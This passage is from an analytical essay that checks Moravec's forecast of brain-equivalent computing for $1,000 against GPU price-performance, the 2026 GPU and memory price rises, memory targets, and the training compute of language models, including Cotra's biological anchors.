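The results are closer than they look. At 32 bits, the first and fourth rows nearly agree, although one covers mostly gaming cards and the other covers none. The results differ more at 16 bits because Del Sozzo and colleagues combine ordinary and matrix units in a single series. They argue that this is right because both kinds share the chip's limited space. Epoch AI's later studies, which separate the two, found growth of only 30% a year at 16 bits. The last row is also the only one adjusted for inflation. Without the adjustment, its growth rate falls to 45%, close to the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

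The sales series is short, and the timing of new products affects it strongly. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 90% interval for the overall growth rate runs from 36% to 66%. Comparing the first quarter with the last gives 40% a year, because purchases in early 2023 included a large share of cheaper chips. Export rules also distort the average. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for China, provided about a third as much computing per dollar as the H100. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on the H20 in the first quarter of 2025 and almost nothing by the end of the year, which raised the average without any improvement in the chips themselves.

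All of these rates are slower than the doubling every 12 to 18 months that Moravec reported for the 1980s and 1990s. GPUs brought the price of computing closer to his curve mainly through a one-time jump, when buyers could switch from ordinary processors to hardware that did far more arithmetic per dollar. Since then, the best GPUs for home buyers have improved more slowly than he assumed.

### Lower precision and Huang's law

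Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described much faster progress. In its original form, Huang's law held that GPUs become 25 times as fast every five years, which means doubling every 13 months. Epoch AI compared this with its data on 470 GPUs and found that it strongly overstated the trend. In 2024 Nvidia presented a newer version, a thousandfold gain in eight years. The company compared the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion.

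The P100's operations used 16 bits and the B200's used 4, which accounts for a factor of four. Another factor of two comes from sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. It works only if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Without these two changes, the gain is:

20,000 / 19 / 4 / 2 ≈ 130

A 130-fold gain in eight years is large, but part of it came from more expensive hardware. The B200 joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, and Nvidia's prices have risen steadily. Epoch AI compared the P100 with the GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, and adjusted both prices for inflation. The newer chip performs about 200 times as well, counting bits, and costs 5.5 times as much. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold over nine years, doubling every 1.7 years.

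Lower precision also contributed to the long trend. Over the 18 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues cover, speed per dollar rises about 470-fold in the 16-bit series, at 41% a year, and about 130-fold in the 32-bit series, at 31% a year. The difference is a factor of about 3.5, or nearly two of the nine doublings in the 16-bit series. Most of it reflects the change to shorter numbers and the matrix units built for them, because the 16-bit series used 32-bit speeds until 2016. The true contribution of lower precision is probably larger, because since 2020 the 32-bit series has included TF32, a matrix format that keeps only 19 of the 32 bits when it multiplies.

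Progress was much slower at 64 bits, where no such shortcut was available. Even on the chips with the most 64-bit units, speed grew by only 40% a year. Prices rose by 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew by about 22% a year, doubling every three and a half years.

The gain from cutting precision is legitimate if the program works equally well with shorter numbers, as neural networks often do. But there is little precision left to cut, because Nvidia's current chips already support 4-bit numbers and two more halvings would reach a single bit. Even if developers could use numbers that short, they would gain only another factor of four.

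### Whether the gains are running out

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in December 2025 that hardware progress was close to its limits. According to *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a debate on The MAD Podcast in which he took part, he thinks physical constraints, such as the need to move data between memory and processor, hold progress back. Dettmers developed widely used methods for running and adapting language models with numbers stored in fewer bits. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he wrote that Nvidia had built findings from his research into its Blackwell chips. He had left the field in 2024, partly because work on reducing the number of bits was bringing diminishing returns.

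The chips people bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those of 2024, according to Epoch AI's sales figures, which seems to contradict him. But the improvement in the newest chip came almost entirely from 4-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the B300, the GPU inside a GB300, a speed of 14,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 4,500 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying each speed by its number of bits gives 56,000 and 36,000 trillion. Epoch AI's figure of 200 times the P100 only makes sense if Epoch AI used the 4-bit speed.

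A developer who needs 8 or 16 bits therefore gets about 64% of the score. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300 has 2.33 times the price-performance of an H100 at its 2025 price, and the previous chip, the GB200, has 1.76 times. Taking 64% of 2.33 gives about 1.5, so the GB300 offers less 16-bit computing per dollar than the GB200. This is what one would expect if Dettmers is right, but two chips with estimated prices are not enough to establish that progress has ended.

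Dan Fu, a vice president at the AI company Together AI, replied that developers use existing chips inefficiently. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that even leading training runs often reach only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and that running finished models often uses less than 10% of it. Better software and 4-bit training could therefore bring large gains on hardware that companies already own. Fu's job is to write such software, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the low utilisation does leave substantial room for improvement.

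Fu's reply concerns how much of a chip's speed people use, while price-performance studies measure the speed on the specification, so it does not refute Dettmers. Going from 20% to full use would equal 2.3 doublings, but no real program reaches full use, and developers could make this gain only once. A reader of Dettmers (2025) asked about analog devices such as memristors, which can store a number and compute with it in the same place. If manufacturers could mass-produce them, these devices would avoid much of the data movement that worries Dettmers, but nobody yet sells one that competes with a $300 graphics card.

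### When $1,000 bought each target

The 1988 target of 10^13 operations per second came within reach first. At $149, the HD 7790 provided 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000, so by March 2013 at the latest, $1,000 worth of gaming cards had enough peak speed to meet it. That price excludes the rest of the computer.

A complete computer took longer to reach the 1988 target, but by 2023 at the latest, one could be built for $1,000. Moravec had forecast this by 2030. AMD's RX 7600, released in 2023, cost $270 and had a peak 32-bit speed of 2.14 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about twice the target. The remaining $730 was comfortably enough for the other parts of a home computer.

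Counting instructions, as Moravec did, halves the figure to 1.07 × 10^13, because a GPU multiplies and adds in one instruction. AMD's rating also assumes that each arithmetic unit starts two instructions per clock cycle, which it can do only with certain pairs of instructions. Without that assumption, the computer reaches about half the target.

The 1998 target, 10^14, is harder to date, and the date depends mostly on numerical precision. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, $1,000 worth of RX 7600 cards gives 7.9 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The card's 2025 successor, the 8-gigabyte RX 9060 XT, launched at $299 with a peak speed of 2.56 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 8.6 × 10^13 per $1,000. Both fall just short of the target. In the twelve years between the HD 7790 and the RX 9060 XT, 32-bit speed per dollar rose only sevenfold, doubling every 4.3 years. These are only two cards, but they support Epoch AI's finding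 that the best buys improve more slowly than the average.

With 16-bit matrix arithmetic, gaming cards passed the target much earlier. Nvidia's RTX 2080, which went on sale in September 2018 at prices from $699, has 368 matrix units and a clock of 1.71 billion ticks a second:

368 × 64 × 2 × 1.71 × 10^9 ≈ 8.1 × 10^13 operations per second

That comes to 1.15 × 10^14 per $1,000. The card reaches this figure only if it also keeps its running totals in 16 bits, which adds rounding errors. With 32-bit totals, it runs at half the speed and misses the target.

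By November 2025, a complete $1,000 computer could meet the 16-bit version of the target. The cheapest RTX 5070 graphics card in the United States then cost $480, according to TechSpot (2026), a website that tests computer hardware. The card's matrix units can do 1.2 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit totals. The remaining $520 was just about enough to buy the rest of a basic computer. This is the most favourable reading of Moravec's forecast that still counts the price of a whole computer.

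AI chips provide less computing per dollar than gaming cards, because Nvidia charges data centres much more and their chips carry costlier memory. Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 was 1.4 × 10^12 operations × bits per second for each dollar. For 16-bit numbers, that gives:

$1,000 × 1.4 × 10^12 / 16 ≈ 9 × 10^13 operations per second

The GB300 accounted for more than half of that quarter's spending, and its score is based on its 4-bit speed. Using its 16-bit speed instead lowers the average to about 7 × 10^13 per $1,000. With a doubling time of 1.7 years, that average would have reached the target of 10^14 at some point in 2026. Google's TPU v6e had already passed the target in 2024, with 2.2 × 10^14 per $1,000, but that figure is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Using 8-bit speeds, the average purchase passed the target in early 2025.

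These prices are for the chips alone. If the rest of a server costs as much as its chips, every date comes one doubling, or 1.7 years, later. The dates are later still if they are based on sustained rather than peak speed. At the 20% of peak that Fu reports for large training runs, $1,000 worth of AI chips at the end of 2025 delivered about 1.4 × 10^13 operations per second, enough for the 1988 target but only a seventh of the 1998 one. A single chip at home would probably sustain a larger share of its peak speed, since large runs lose much of their time to communication between thousands of chips.

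Adjusting for inflation gives earlier dates for when computers reached Moravec's brain-equivalent speed at his price. His $1,000 in 1997 was worth about $1,900 in 2023, enough for seven RX 7600 cards with a combined peak speed of 1.5 × 10^14 32-bit floating-point operations per second. For AI chips at 16 bits, the adjusted date is early 2025.

| What $1,000 buys | 1988 target (10^13) | 1998 target (10^14) |
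|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards alone, 32 bits | by March 2013 | just missed in 2025 |
| Gaming cards alone, 32 bits, in 1997 dollars | by March 2013 | by 2023 |
| Gaming cards alone, 16-bit matrices | by March 2013 | September 2018 |
| Complete home computer, 32 bits | by 2023 | not yet |
| Complete home computer, 16-bit matrices | by 2023 | by November 2025 |
| Average AI chip, 16 bits | before 2023 | 2026, if the trend held |
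| Average AI chip, 16 bits, in 1997 dollars | before 2023 | early 2025 |

The fourth row comes closest to the machine Moravec described. The $1,000 computer of 2023 was 2.2 doublings short of his 1998 target. With the doubling time of 2.46 years that Epoch AI measured for GPUs in general, a $1,000 computer would reach the target in late 2028, before his deadline of 2030. With the 4.3-year doubling time between AMD's two cards, it would take until the end of 2032. Both dates assume that prices keep following the trend, which they did not do in 2026.

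### The price rises of 2026

Graphics card prices rose 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (November 2026). Each month TechSpot records the lowest in-stock price for each card in ten countries, so its figures describe what a careful buyer would pay. A 35% rise reverses 0.43 of a doubling in performance per dollar, or about a year of progress at the pace Epoch AI measured up to 2021.

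Between November 2025 and February 2026, the cheapest RTX 5070 in the United States went from $480 to $550, which left $450 for the rest of a $1,000 computer. Prices of some cards then eased. In July the 8-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti sold for $360, below its launch price of $380 (TechSpot, 2026). A month later prices were rising again, and TechSpot found that the 16-gigabyte version of the same card had gone from $570 to $730. By October even the RTX 5050, one of Nvidia's cheapest current cards, cost $420, 68% above its list price.

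*GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (Bendle, 2026) attributes much of the price rise to the increasing cost of the cards' memory, which AI data centres also need. The 8-gigabyte RX 9060 XT, the card that came closest to the 1998 target at 32 bits, had reached $359 by August. At that price, $1,000 buys 7.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than the same amount bought with the RX 7600 in 2023.

The price of Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 5090, has changed the most. The card has a peak speed of 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s on its ordinary 32-bit units, so a single card is brain-equivalent on Moravec's estimate. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second, but that is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Halving it once for sparsity and twice for precision gives 4.2 × 10^14 operations per second at 16 bits. The August 2026 price comes from Bendle, and the rest of the price history comes from two Tom's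 Hardware reports, *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* and *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*.

| Date | Price of an RTX 5090 | 32-bit FLOP/s per $1,000 | 16-bit matrix operations per second per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, January 2025 | $1,999 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 2.1 × 10^14 |
| September 2025 | $2,250 | 4.7 × 10^13 | 1.9 × 10^14 |
| August 2026 | $4,288 | 2.4 × 10^13 | 9.8 × 10^13 |
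| 1 September 2026 | $4,999 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 8.4 × 10^13 |
| Later in September 2026, highest third-party price | $9,500 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 4.4 × 10^13 |

At its launch price, the card offered twice the 1998 target per $1,000 at 16 bits. By August 2026, a price increase had put it below the target. The increase, from $1,999 to $4,999, undid 1.3 doublings of computing per dollar, or more than three years of progress at 2.46 years per doubling. At the highest price, $1,000 bought barely more computing at 32 bits than the 1988 target.

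The increases may not last. In early December, PlayGround.ru's *GeForce RTX 5090 подешевела почти на 15% за месяц* reported that the price of the RTX 5090 had fallen by almost 15% in a month, and Schilling's *GeForce RTX 5090* also describes its price as falling. But prices were still rising for cheaper cards, which matter more for a $1,000 computer. The 16-gigabyte RX 9060 XT rose by 22.7% in the same month. In early November, *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month* (Leong, 2026) had reported that the industry expected Nvidia to add up to $500 to its list prices, after AMD had raised its own. Two weeks later Nvidia's shares were falling sharply, but *Whether it's Black Friday or a CEO scandal* (James, 2026) found no sign that its graphics cards were getting cheaper.

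Moravec's curve is based on the prices people pay for computing, so a shortage that raises prices counts against his forecast just as slower engineering would. He expected competition in a huge market to keep progress going. The AI market of 2026 is far larger than any he described, but its biggest customers are companies that can outbid households for the same chips and memory.

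## The memory half of the forecast

Moravec's target for a brain-equivalent computer included 100 million megabytes of memory, which is 100 terabytes (TB) or 100,000 gigabytes (GB). Home computers are much further from this target than from his target for speed, and memory prices have fallen too slowly since 2010 to close the gap by 2030.

### One megabyte per MIPS

Moravec assumed that the brain keeps most of its memory in its synapses. Molecular changes can put a synapse into any of several distinguishable states, and he allowed one byte (eight bits) for each synapse:

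100 trillion synapses × 1 byte = 100 trillion bytes, or 100 million megabytes.

Moravec had estimated the brain's speed at 100 million MIPS, so by his estimates the brain had one megabyte of memory per MIPS. Computers had kept to about the same ratio since the 1940s. The earliest electronic ones had a few thousand bytes and did a few thousand calculations a second. For a medium-sized computer of 1980 both figures were about a million, and for a supercomputer of 1990 about a billion.

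Dividing memory by speed gives roughly the time a computer needs to run once through its memory, which at this ratio is one second. Moravec thought customers kept the ratio steady by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or memory. The original 1984 Macintosh had 1/8 megabyte of memory and ran at 1/2 MIPS. People considered it very fast, but it could run only small programs because it had so little memory. The last model with the same speed had four megabytes and was intolerably slow.

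The match between brains and computers is weaker evidence than it looks. The figure of one byte per synapse was a guess, and Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses goes up to 10^15, which would need 1,000 TB at that rate. Moravec's speed figure is also for a program that uses efficient shortcuts to imitate groups of a thousand neurons, while his memory figure covers every synapse separately. A program that takes the shortcuts might need far less memory.

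### Supercomputers and graphics cards

Supercomputers had this much memory by 2008. Roadrunner had 98 TB, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *First to Break the petaFLOPS Barrier* (2008). LineShine, the current leader, must have at least 11,300 TB, because the equations in its Linpack run take up that much space at eight bytes per number.

| Machine | Memory | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory ÷ speed |
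|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's rule | 100 TB | 10^14 | 1 second |
| Roadrunner, 2008 | 98 TB | 1.03 × 10^15 | 0.1 seconds |
| LineShine, 2026 | at least 11,300 TB | 2.2 × 10^18 | 0.005 seconds |
| AMD RX 9060 XT, 2025 | 8 GB | 2.56 × 10^13 | 0.0003 seconds |
| Nvidia B300, 2025 | 270 GB | 2.25 × 10^15 (16 bits) | 0.0001 seconds |

Moravec stated his rule in terms of instructions, and measured that way, the supercomputers come within a factor of four of it. If each core executes one instruction per clock tick, the ratio of memory to speed is about 0.26 seconds for Roadrunner and at least 0.5 seconds for LineShine.

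No choice of unit rescues the rule for graphics cards. For the 8-gigabyte RX 9060 XT, the calculation is:

8 × 10^9 bytes / 2.56 × 10^13 FLOP/s ≈ 0.0003 seconds

Four of these cards would reach the 1998 speed target, but their combined memory would be only 32 GB, about 1/3,000 of the memory target. Counting a multiplication and an addition as one instruction doubles the ratio of memory to speed. Putting one card in a computer with 32 GB of main memory raises the ratio fivefold. Even with both changes, the computer has about 1/300 of the memory the rule requires.

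Moravec had allowed for exceptions, writing that audio and video processors have many MIPS for each megabyte. Graphics cards began as video hardware of this kind, but he did not anticipate that they would become the cheapest way to reach his speed target.

### Why memory fell behind

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled in size every 3.3 years between 2007 and 2025. Its bandwidth, the number of bytes it can deliver per second, doubled every 3.4 years, while the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.4 years. At these rates, arithmetic becomes about 6,000 times as fast over 18 years and memory 44 times as large. Memory per dollar grew 9% a year, doubling every eight years.

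Most working memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitor must hold enough charge for the chip to detect, so engineers cannot shrink it as freely as a transistor. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that DRAM chips used to quadruple in capacity every three to six years, but that the next fourfold gain, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten. Moravec had expected memory chips with tens of billions of bits by about 2007, so his forecast for DRAM was many years too early.

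AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips placed right beside the processor. Taller stacks are harder to make, and the price per gigabyte of HBM rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025. The price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025.

Chip designers had easier ways to speed up arithmetic, mainly matrix units and shorter numbers. Shorter numbers also save memory, since an 8-bit number takes half the space of a 16-bit one.

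### Why language models need so much memory

A language model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. To write a token, the computer reads weights from memory and multiplies them by numbers that represent the text so far. It must finish each token before starting the next, so it reads weights again for every token. With a single user, it typically does one multiplication and one addition for each weight it reads.

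This leaves a fast chip mostly idle. The B300 can do 4.5 × 10^15 FLOPs a second at 8 bits. At two FLOPs per one-byte weight, it would need 2.25 × 10^15 bytes a second from memory to stay fully busy. By Ma and Patterson's figures, eight stacks of HBM4, a newer type of memory than the B300 uses, deliver about 1.3 × 10^13 bytes a second, or 0.6% of that.

Data centres reduce the problem by using each weight they fetch for many users at once. A home computer usually has one user, so low bandwidth slows it most. Reading a prompt is less of a problem, because the computer can process all the prompt's tokens together.

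Many recent models divide their weights into groups called experts and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 experts. Using only a few reduces how much the computer has to read from memory, but all the experts still have to be stored there. The computer also stores intermediate results for each conversation, which take up more space as the conversation gets longer.

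### What 100 terabytes costs

McCallum, who compiled the list of processor prices, also collected memory prices from 1957 to 2018. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* adjusts them for inflation and finds that DRAM became ten times cheaper every 5.1 years on average. At the rate since 2010, the same drop would take 14 years, or 18.5 years based on a second series from the research firm Objective Analysis. AI Impacts could not tell whether the two series share data, so the second may add little evidence that the decline has slowed.

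Moravec's memory target looked reachable until this slowdown. DRAM cost $11 to $15 per gigabyte in 2008, according to Tom's Hardware's *Scientist says RAM pricing has reverted to normalized 2007 levels*. At that price, 100 TB would have cost $1.1 million to $1.5 million. At the long-run rate of decline, the cost of 100 TB would have fallen to $1,000 by about 2024.

Instead, 100 TB costs about as much now as it did then. BottleneckPC's *Best RAM Deals November 2026* (2026) lists 32 GB of DDR5, the type in most new computers, for about $485, and 16 GB of the older DDR4 for $130. Before the shortage, 32 GB of DDR4 sold for as little as $44, according to Liu's *RAM price index 2026*. The table shows when 100 TB would cost $1,000 from each of these starting prices, with the projection from the $44 price beginning in 2025.

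| Starting price | Cost of 100 TB | Tenfold cheaper every 5.1 years | Every 14 years | Every 18.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4, lowest before the shortage | $140,000 | 2036 | 2055 | 2065 |
| DDR4, November 2026 | $810,000 | 2041 | 2067 | 2080 |
| DDR5, November 2026 | $1.5 million | 2043 | 2071 | 2085 |

Nothing since 2010 supports the dates in the third column. At the 14-year rate, the memory target becomes affordable in the 2050s at the earliest, more than two decades after Moravec's deadline. Using $2,000 today in place of his $1,000 brings that date forward by only four years.

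Flash and disk storage are much cheaper, but far slower. A 2 TB flash drive cost €373 in April 2026, up from €190, according to DropReference's *Why does your RAM cost more than your graphics card in 2026* (2026). Disk storage cost $0.015 per gigabyte in 2024, according to Cost of Computing, an unsigned website. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that the market researcher TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. The reading times and power below assume that all the devices work at once and, except for disks, are based on Ma and Patterson's approximate figures.

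| 100 TB of | Price | Time to read it once | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | $2.4–4.4 million (2027 forecast) | 0.03 seconds | 83 kilowatts |
| DDR5 | $1.5 million (November 2026) | 1.3 seconds | 19 kilowatts |
| Flash | €19,000 (April 2026) | 17 minutes | 1.2 kilowatts |
| Disk | $1,500 (2024) | many hours | not estimated |

Reading all of a computer's DDR5 memory takes close to Moravec's one second. Disks nearly meet his price, and do meet it when adjusted for inflation, but a language model reading all its weights from disk would take hours to generate one token. Ma and Patterson propose stacking flash chips the way manufacturers stack DRAM in HBM. Such a stack would hold 512 GB and take about 0.3 seconds to read. Flash wears out when rewritten repeatedly, so it suits a model that has finished training better than one that keeps learning. This limitation fits Moravec's plan for large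 computers to do the learning and cheap ones to run copies.

### The shortage of 2026

AI data centres caused most of the rise in memory prices. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Howell (2026) attributes the shortage to the data centres' demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The market research firm IDC (2026) adds that the main producers have deliberately put profit ahead of volume.

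Revenue from DRAM rose by 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew by only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price therefore rose about 4.5-fold. MemRadar (2026), which tracks shop prices, found a similar rise in September, when the median price of DDR5 was 361% higher than a year earlier. At the rate of improvement since 2010, a 4.5-fold increase undoes about nine years of progress.

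The computer scientist Daniel Lemire estimated that 20 years of progress in memory prices had been lost, because memory cost about as much per gigabyte in August 2026 as in 2007. Tom's Hardware found that, after inflation, the price was back at its 2011 level, which makes the loss closer to 15 years.

AI companies are paying the higher prices too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash make up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will make up 68% in 2027.

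Micron expects the memory shortage to worsen through 2028 (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). Samsung and SK Hynix also expect it to continue for years, partly because newer chips are more complex to make (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). These companies benefit when customers expect shortages, but TrendForce also forecasts that DRAM prices will rise by a further 8% to 31% during 2027.

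### Whether a brain needs 100 terabytes

Language models give some reason to think that Moravec's memory figure is too high. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 0.67 TB at one byte each, about 1/150 of his figure. Yet it can answer questions on more subjects than any one person has studied. Enough memory to hold its weights cost about $920 at the lowest DDR4 price before the shortage, and about $5,500 as DDR4 or $10,000 as DDR5 in November 2026.

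Besides answering questions, a brain uses its synapses to store a lifetime of personal memories and the skills of seeing and moving, and the synapses keep changing as the person learns. A machine that did all of this might need much more than 0.67 TB, though nobody has shown that it would need a byte for every synapse.

If 1 TB is enough, $1,000 would buy the required memory 28 years earlier at the 14-year rate. The date would be 2027 if projected from the lowest price before the shortage, or 2043 if projected from the DDR5 price of November 2026. Moravec's deadline of 2030 falls between the two, so even with this much lower target, whether memory meets his forecast depends on how soon the shortage ends.

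## Computing used to train and run large language models

Users download DeepSeek-V3 already trained. The company that made it did the training on far more hardware than a user needs to run it. Moravec expected AI to work this way. He wrote in 1998 that each animal has to learn for itself, but engineers can copy what one robot has learned into others. He imagined big computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, working through large sets of examples under human supervision. The makers would then install the results in great numbers of robots with modest processors. Programs that recognised text and speech already worked like this in the 1990s. They took months or years to train, but each customer's copy came fully trained.

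AI companies now make language models the same way, but they train them on much more powerful computers than the factory computer Moravec imagined. His factory computer would run at 10^17 operations per second if a robot's computer ran at the 1998 target of 10^14. It could have trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in about five weeks. GPT-4, from 2023, would have taken nearly seven years, and GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, about three centuries.

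### How researchers estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, over and over. For each token, the computer first works forward through the model to make its prediction, which takes 2 FLOPs per weight. It then compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and works backward through the model to find out how each weight contributed to the error. The backward step takes about 4 FLOPs per weight, 2 to trace the error to the layer before and 2 to work out how the weight should change. The total is therefore:

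training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Nearly all of a model's parameters are weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, the figure Epoch AI lists. In a model that uses only some of its experts for each token, only the active parameters count. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's total.

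Many companies keep these numbers secret. Researchers can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they sustained and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute this way, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs. When the hardware is unknown too, Epoch AI works from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known, and then uses the curves to estimate another model's compute from its scores. On models where Epoch AI could check the answer, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Errors of that size matter little in a comparison with the brain, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of a thousand or more.

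All these figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more in total.

### A lifetime of brain computing

A person of 30 has lived for about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds. At the speed Moravec estimated in 1998, the brain has by then done:

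10^14 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^23 operations

The table shows how long a brain would need, at that speed, to do as many operations as each training run. The figure for GPT-3 comes from the formula, and the figure for xAI's Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI. The others come from Bhatia (2026), *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOPs) | Equivalent brain time at 10^14 per second |
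|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2 days |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10^21 | 1.6 years |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 100 years |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 820 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6,700 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | about 300,000 years |

Training GPT-3 took more than three lifetimes of computing, and training GPT-6 Astra took about 10,000. Some companies do not publish enough to estimate the computing used in their latest training runs, so there may have been larger runs.

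Using a higher estimate of the brain's computing speed delays the date when a training run first exceeded a lifetime of brain computation by only a few years. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 10^24 FLOPs in a lifetime, which OpenAI passed with GPT-3.5 in 2022. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, the lifetime total is 10^26 FLOPs, which xAI passed in 2025 when it used 4.6 × 10^26 to train Grok-3. Runs of at least 10^23 FLOPs soon became common. Epoch AI counted 11 models above that level in 2020 and 81 by 2024.

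GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs, but it often failed at simple arithmetic and could not do most of what a 30-year-old can. By Moravec's estimate, its training used three lifetimes of human computing, but with the methods of 2020 that was not enough to match a person. This may be because his figure for the brain is too low, but there is also good evidence that language models learn much less from each example than people do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 440 million tokens in 30 years. GPT-3 trained on nearly 700 times as many, and Llama 3.1 on about 35,000 times as many.

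The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage because their training starts from random numbers, while evolution has already settled how the parts of a baby's brain connect and how they learn. Moravec's argument from the size of the human genome implies that it cannot supply much ready-made knowledge, but a few billion bits would be plenty for a very good set of learning rules. The models also cover far more subjects than a person does, which accounts for some of the extra computing.

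### Cotra's lifetime anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the lifetime comparison part of a formal forecast. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used six estimates of the training compute required, called anchors, each based on a biological quantity. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that training takes about as much computing as a brain does while a person grows up. Using Carlsmith's central figure, she got 10^24 FLOPs and adjusted it upward because she expected artificial networks to learn less efficiently than brains.

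Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. Her highest anchor, about 10^41 FLOPs, was an estimate of the computing done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors over evolution. She gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which were based on how much training a neural network would need if it took about as much computing to run as a brain does.

Her caution about the lifetime anchor was justified. GPT-3.5 used more than 10^24 FLOPs and did not transform the economy, so the unadjusted anchor was too low for the methods of 2022. The adjusted version is harder to judge. If artificial networks need a thousand times as much computing as a brain to learn the same things, the anchor rises to 10^27, which GPT-6 Astra has only just come close to. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work. *Our latest work*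 reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This was one organisation's test of a few kinds of office work, and it is too early to say how models of this size will affect the economy.

Cotra also made assumptions about how fast the affordable amount of training compute would grow. She expected computing per dollar to double every 2.5 years, which is close to the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's chips at 32 bits but slower than the rate they measured at 16 bits. She expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, which was somewhat high for a final training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart of Epoch AI's estimates, puts the most expensive final run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars.

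Cotra seems to have been much too cautious about how fast methods would improve. She expected the computing needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that better methods cut the computing needed to run a model of given ability about threefold a year, which halves it in less than eight months. Their estimate is for running models and hers was for training them, but using a smaller model to get the same ability is a common improvement that can save computing in both. If training methods improved anywhere near as fast, the requirement under every anchor has been falling faster than Cotra assumed.

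### Running a trained model

A finished model needs only the forward step, at about 2 FLOPs per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. For DeepSeek-V3, writing 20 tokens a second takes:

2 × 37 × 10^9 × 20 ≈ 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is 1.5% of the 1998 target and 15% of the 1988 target. Twenty tokens a second is about 15 words a second, six times as fast as people usually talk. At the speed of conversation, the model would need only 0.25% of the 1998 target. AMD's $149 graphics card of 2013 had a peak speed of 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, enough for the arithmetic of running DeepSeek-V3 at 20 tokens a second, but its memory was far too small and too slow for the weights.

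The same calculation for other models whose makers have published their size gives:

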